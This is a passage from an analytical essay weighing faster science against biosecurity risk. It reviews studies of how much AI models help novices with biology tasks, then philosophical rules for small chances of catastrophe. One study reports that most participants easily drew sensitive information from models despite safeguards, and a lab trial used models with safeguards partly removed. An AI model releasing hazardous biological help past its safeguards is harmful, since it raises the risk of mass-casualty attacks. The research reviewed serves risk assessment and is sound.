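Clancy's own colleagues raise another objection. According to Berger and Oehlsen, the funder's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts he used "badly underestimate" the risks in coming decades. Berger and Oehlsen find this view unusually plausible because of the team's expertise and because of evidence that has become public since the tournament, though the team may share the tournament experts' bias toward worry.

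Berger and Oehlsen do not give the team's own estimate, but we can calculate how high the risk would have to be for science to fail the test. If we ignore extinction, the true risk of death would have to be more than 3 times the experts' figure, or more than 60 times the superforecasters'. If we include extinction, the experts' figure is already high enough for anyone who values the future at more than 500 years of present welfare. The funder has responded by giving about 20 percent of its money for improving science to projects that should also help biosecurity.

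### Does AI make biological attacks easier?

Much of the newer evidence is about whether AI could replace the skilled colleagues an attacker would otherwise need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

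An epidemic of that size is small in Clancy's model, where even the mildest pandemic kills 80 million people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would happen if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus and gave attackers practical help. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, with an expected toll of about 10,000 deaths a year. That is about a thousandth of the toll at Clancy's break-even rate. AI would change his answer only if it made the very largest pandemics more likely.

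Researchers have also directly tested how much AI helps beginners, and the results depend heavily on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments biology problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

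*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use AI as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

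AI may still have helped a little, since the people who had it tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong's group estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore probably rules out a fourfold improvement like the one on the computer tasks, but not a doubling. Laboratory work takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

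The trial used models from the summer of 2025, with some of their safeguards removed, and much stronger models have come out since. Its participants were beginners, and a trained biologist who already has the manual skills might gain more from a model that can answer difficult questions, or might need it less.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, though they had expected it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test.

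The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results. The outbreak could be accidental or deliberate, but would have to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.7 percent when the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it. They did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7 percent of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030.

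If better AI models eventually made every size of engineered pandemic five times as likely, the added risk of death based on the experts' forecasts would rise to about 0.19 percent. That is above Clancy's break-even rate, even without counting extinction. The risk based on the superforecasters' forecasts would be about 0.01 percent, still far below that rate. This calculation may count some of the danger twice, since the tournament's participants had probably already allowed for some help from AI.

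Slowing academic science might not prevent this increase, because AI could help attackers use biology that scientists have already published. Protections against misuse might do more. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

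## Rules for acting on a small chance of ruin

Clancy thought faster science was probably worth the risk, but he would not multiply the small chance that he was wrong by the value of humanity's future. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules often conflict.

Suppose a new technology would make everyone's life 10 percent better for 50 years, a gain of 5 years of present welfare in Clancy's units. The technology might also kill everyone soon after people start using it. Experts put the chance somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, and nobody can narrow the range. Should we use it?

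### Expected value and fanaticism

One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If we count only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, extinction would mean losing 40 years of present welfare. Since the technology would gain us 5 years without extinction, the break-even probability is 5 / (5 + 40), or 11 percent, and the technology has positive expected value anywhere in the experts' range. If we also count future people, and humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size and standard of living, the break-even probability is about 1 in 200,000. The expected loss is then 1 year if the probability of extinction is one in a million, so we should go ahead, but 10,000 years if it is one in a hundred, so we should not.

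When the probability is poorly known, the rule uses the average of the possible figures, weighted by how plausible each one is, and the highest figures have the most effect on the result. If each tenfold interval in the range is equally plausible, the average is about 1 in 900, which makes the technology a very bad bet for anyone who counts the million years. If the risk had to be either one in a million or one in a hundred, they would have to be more than 99.96 percent sure of the lower figure before going ahead.

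This may be a reasonable degree of caution, but the rule gives stranger results as the stakes rise. Suppose the technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of letting humanity spread through the galaxy and enjoy a future worth 10¹⁵ years of present welfare. The expected gain is a million years, which outweighs even a 1 percent chance of extinction, so the decision now depends on a guess that nobody can check.

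Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) applies the term to disasters as well as benefits, so a fanatic would also make large sacrifices to lower the chance of an extreme disaster very slightly. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. The research has the higher expected value.

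### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

Most people would rather spend money on preventing malaria than on a tiny chance of preventing ruin. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any rule that supports this choice, however much is at stake, has one of two implausible consequences. Either it sometimes permits giving up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

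They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years. This seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9 percent of the previous probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

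There are only three ways to respond. A reckless rule accepts every trade. A timid rule refuses at least one, however much larger the new prize is. A third rule ranks each ticket above the one before it but does not rank the final ticket above the first, so it gives up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end in something better than its starting point.

Timidity sounds the most sensible, and the simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas object that how much good we can do would then depend on events we can't affect. If enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe's value would already be near the limit, and greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that avoiding fanaticism in every case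 means giving up at least one of three very plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse.

Wilkinson adds that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. I think these results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1 percent chance of extinction is negligible. They are a much weaker reason to trust a calculation that depends on a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because nobody can tell that probability from 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

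Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless rule ranks any chance, however small, of an infinite reward above any finite good. Someone who followed it would have to choose between technologies by their chances of leading to infinite happiness, and could ignore both the 5 years of benefit and the million-year future.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that we treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. According to Wilkinson, Monton's main argument is that people live only once. The usual defense of expected value is that wins and losses average out over many choices, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson replies that a great many people make moral choices, so some of their long shots will eventually succeed. This reply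 works better for charity than for extinction, because nobody would be left to bet again if humanity went extinct.

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities goes back to a puzzle about a dice game that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the version that philosophers now use, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. The French naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777 that players should ignore any outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that he chose this figure because it was about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men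 ignore. But they may be wrong to ignore it.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen lists two other cutoffs in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Condorcet, another 18th-century French thinker, suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he lets people choose their own within reason. The table applies the three cutoffs to the example, counting the next million years.

| Rule | Risk of one in a million | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Risk of one in a hundred |
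|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no cutoff | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Buffon's cutoff | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Condorcet's cutoff | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Monton's cutoff | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Monton's cutoff would exclude only the most extreme fanatical arguments, such as the one about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and would not affect ordinary estimates of extinction risk. Buffon's cutoff does change the answer, but it would be dangerous as a policy. If people followed it and accepted 1,000 technologies that each had a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing everyone, they would ignore each risk and face a total risk of about 5 percent.

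Whether a risk falls below a fixed cutoff also depends on how we describe the risk. Kosonen points out that the chance of a pandemic causing extinction during one particular hour in 2055 might be tiny even if the total risk is high. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 1 in 1.8 million on any given day. Someone who applied Buffon's cutoff to each day separately would ignore the whole risk.

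A more careful version ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the far ends of the ranking, so dividing the danger into days makes no difference. Kosonen thinks this version would probably still take extinction into account, if outcomes even worse than extinction are likely enough to fill the ignored part at the bottom. But a series of trades can lead people who follow it to pay for something they could have kept for free.

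Some people apply the cutoff to their own chance of making a difference. Kosonen responds with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defense systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If 100,000 systems fire, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance, at least one will almost certainly hit. But if every operator dismisses their own system's chance as too small to matter, none of them fires and everyone dies.

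### When humanity's future is already short

Most of these cases depend on assuming a million-year future, and David Thorstad thinks the people who worry most about extinction are the least entitled to assume one. In *High risk, low reward*, he uses a simple model in which every century is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of 4 centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

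Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, or *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving a 20 percent risk is therefore worth half a century, the same as halving a 2 percent risk. Eliminating the risk for one century is never worth more than one century, however high the risk is, because the same danger returns in the next.

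This changes the answer in the example. If humanity already faces a 20 percent risk every century, its expected future is worth 400 years of present welfare. The break-even probability for the technology then rises to 1.2 percent, so we should go ahead even if the chance of ruin is at the top of the experts' range. If the existing risk is 0.1 percent a century, the break-even probability is about 1 in 20,000.

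Thorstad's argument doesn't apply if humanity is in a short time of perils. He compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. The first person should spend a great deal on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left. If a risk of 20 percent per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the high risk lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century.

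Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far or so soon. Some people hope that a more united humanity would take extinction more seriously. But several countries already have at least 5 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many citizens to protect as each of them does. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

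The argument is valid, and it shows that a high estimate of risk is not enough to make prevention overwhelmingly important. But it requires confidence that the risk will stay high. Here too, the less likely possibility decides the answer. A 10 percent chance that the risk will fall to 0.1 percent after two centuries raises the expected value of the future from 400 years of present welfare to about 6,800, and lowers the break-even probability from 1.2 percent to about 0.07 percent.

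### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached an even more extreme result by studying losses with no known limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that uncertainty about a risk can itself raise the probability we should assign to extreme losses.

Suppose economic shocks follow a bell curve with a known average, but we have to estimate its spread from ten past shocks. If our estimate is exactly right, the chance of a shock more than ten standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 10²³. But the true spread may be larger than our estimate. When we average over all the spreads that fit the data, using a standard prior, the chance rises to about 1 in 1.3 million.

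More data make the tail thinner but never as thin as a bell curve's. With *n* observations, the chance of a shock larger than *y* eventually falls like 1/*y*ⁿ. Suppose a shock of size *y* divides everyone's consumption by e^*y*. With a curvature of 2, as in one of Jones's examples, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so if *c* starts at 1, the shock lowers utility by e^*y* − 1. An exponential outgrows any power of *y*, so the losses rise faster than their probabilities fall, and the expected loss is infinite however many observations we have. Weitzman's own theorem works in the same way, but it is about how much people would give up today for a little more consumption in the future.

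If we took the theorem literally, we would have to spend almost everything we have on preventing such shocks. William Nordhaus, who also studied the economics of climate change, replied that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and people's exposure to loss is unlimited. In the example, the second condition holds only because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If death is the worst that can happen and we count it as zero utility, each person's loss is limited to the utility they have.

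Nordhaus's reply is convincing for our technology. Extinction is a finite loss if the future is finite, so the expected loss is the average risk multiplied by the value of that future. But the answer still depends on the value we choose. If we raise it from a million years to a billion, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200 million. Weitzman's practical conclusion that uncertainty about the tail could matter more than the choice of discount rate also still holds, although economists argue far more about the discount rate.

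### The precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues propose a rule that doesn't need an estimate of the loss. Under this rule, people should not take an action that might plausibly cause ruin on a global scale unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. Those who propose the action have to prove this, and its benefits don't count in its favor.

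The rule applies only to harm that is both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread from one place to the whole world. The authors thought ordinary nuclear power plants could be judged by their costs and benefits, because an accident does most of its damage nearby. They thought the rule did apply to genetically modified crops, because living things reproduce and spread. Their judgment about the crops now looks mistaken. Berger and Oehlsen list these crops, along with vaccines, as hugely beneficial and well-understood technologies that people resist because of safety fears with little basis.

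The argument for the rule is that risks of ruin add up and gains can't cancel them. Someone who accepts a 1 percent chance of ruin 100 times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined, and after 500 times the chance is over 99 percent. The rule therefore clearly forbids our technology if its chance of ruin is one in a hundred. It would probably forbid it at one in a million too, since even that risk leads to certain ruin if people keep taking it forever. But people would take it only a limited number of times, and a thousand technologies with that risk would carry a total risk of 0.1 percent and could bring 5,000 years of present welfare.

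Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that giving up a technology can be dangerous too, so a strict precautionary principle may forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose our technology would also protect humanity from natural disasters that have a 1-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year. Going without it for 1,000 years would carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction. If the technology's own risk is one in a million, refusing it is 1,000 times as dangerous as using it, but if that risk is one in a hundred, using it is ten times as dangerous as refusing it. We need to estimate the probabilities to know which option is safer, because the principle alone doesn't settle it.

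The defenders can reply that we have a long record of natural risks but not of new technologies. That record does limit how much protection we need from nature, and the protection may itself be dangerous. Thorstad notes that some leading extinction researchers oppose work on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same technology to steer one toward Earth. I think the test for systemic and irreversible harm is a good way to choose which technologies need special scrutiny, but a poor way to decide what to do with them.

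### Changing the order of inventions

A society that can't safely use a technology now may be able to make it safer first. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made a general case for this approach, called differential technological development. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink's coauthor Anders Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, some defend against it, and some replace it.

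Suppose our technology has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction, and ten years of work on a defense would cut this to one in a million. With a million-year future, using the technology now brings 5 years of benefit and an expected loss of 10 years. Waiting uses up ten of the 50 good years, which reduces the benefit to 4 years, but it also reduces the expected loss to 1 year. The delay therefore changes an expected net loss of 5 years into an expected net gain of 3, as long as the wait adds no other danger.

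Bans are often less effective. Sandberg finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the ban. For example, governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and few armies seem to have wanted them since. Bans on recreational drugs have failed because the drugs are easy to make in secret and many people want them. Like drugs, a cheap biological weapon would be easier to hide than a laser weapon, though far fewer people would want one than want drugs.

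Sandberg also gives an example of how much the order of inventions can matter. If people had developed vaccines before they began to sail across oceans, the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas might not have happened.

But nobody in the 15th century knew that sailors would need vaccines. Planners today have the same problem, which researchers call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, few people understand its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of scientists who accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far more lethal. He also warns that some protective technologies may create new dangers. Brain implants might help people keep up with a hostile AI, for instance, but others could misuse them.

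The problem is worse for basic science. Nielsen, quoted by Berger and Oehlsen, points out that quantum mechanics led to nuclear weapons and also to semiconductors and much of modern medicine. No committee in 1925 could have sped up the useful applications and slowed the weapons, which illustrates von Neumann's point that the lions can't be separated from the lambs.

Broad defenses need less foresight. For example, a laboratory that reads all the genetic material in a city's wastewater can detect a new virus that no one predicted. But Nielsen thinks there may be some weapons that no defense can stop. The only protection against those weapons may be to avoid the research that leads to them.

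Some AI companies have adopted policies that combine steering with the precautionary principle's burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous ability and committed the company to put matching safeguards in place before going beyond each level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

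Such a policy depends on accurate measurement. A company may test a model and miss a dangerous ability. It also has to test whether its safeguards are adequate, and a one-in-a-million risk is far too small to confirm by trial and error.

### Separate policies for progress and safety

Clancy advises pursuing faster science and safety separately, because changing the speed of science as a whole is a poor way to control the danger. A year's pause would delay every cure along with the few discoveries that could help an attacker. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack harder and has little effect on a cancer laboratory. If a government has one tool that mainly affects progress and another that mainly affects safety, it can usually get more of both by using each for its own purpose.

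The argument assumes that someone uses the second tool. A government that speeds up science but neglects safety gets the danger without the protection, even if a better combination of policies exists. Safety rules can also fail at their purpose. Berger and Oehlsen point out that American ethics boards, which were set up after serious abuses of research subjects, now often delay low-risk studies by months. But too little safety can also hold back progress. A public backlash after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 set back American nuclear power for decades.

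Coefficient Giving deals with this by putting both tools in the same budget. Roughly 20 percent of its science grants should also reduce biological risks, and Berger and Oehlsen believe that this is enough to make the whole set good for biosecurity, though the funder doesn't choose those projects purely for that purpose. If each dollar of the other 80 percent adds one unit of risk, each dollar of the 20 percent has to remove more than four. That seems possible if the other grants add risk only indirectly and slowly, as grants that help agencies choose better projects do. If they directly sped up research on dangerous viruses, 20 percent might be far too little.
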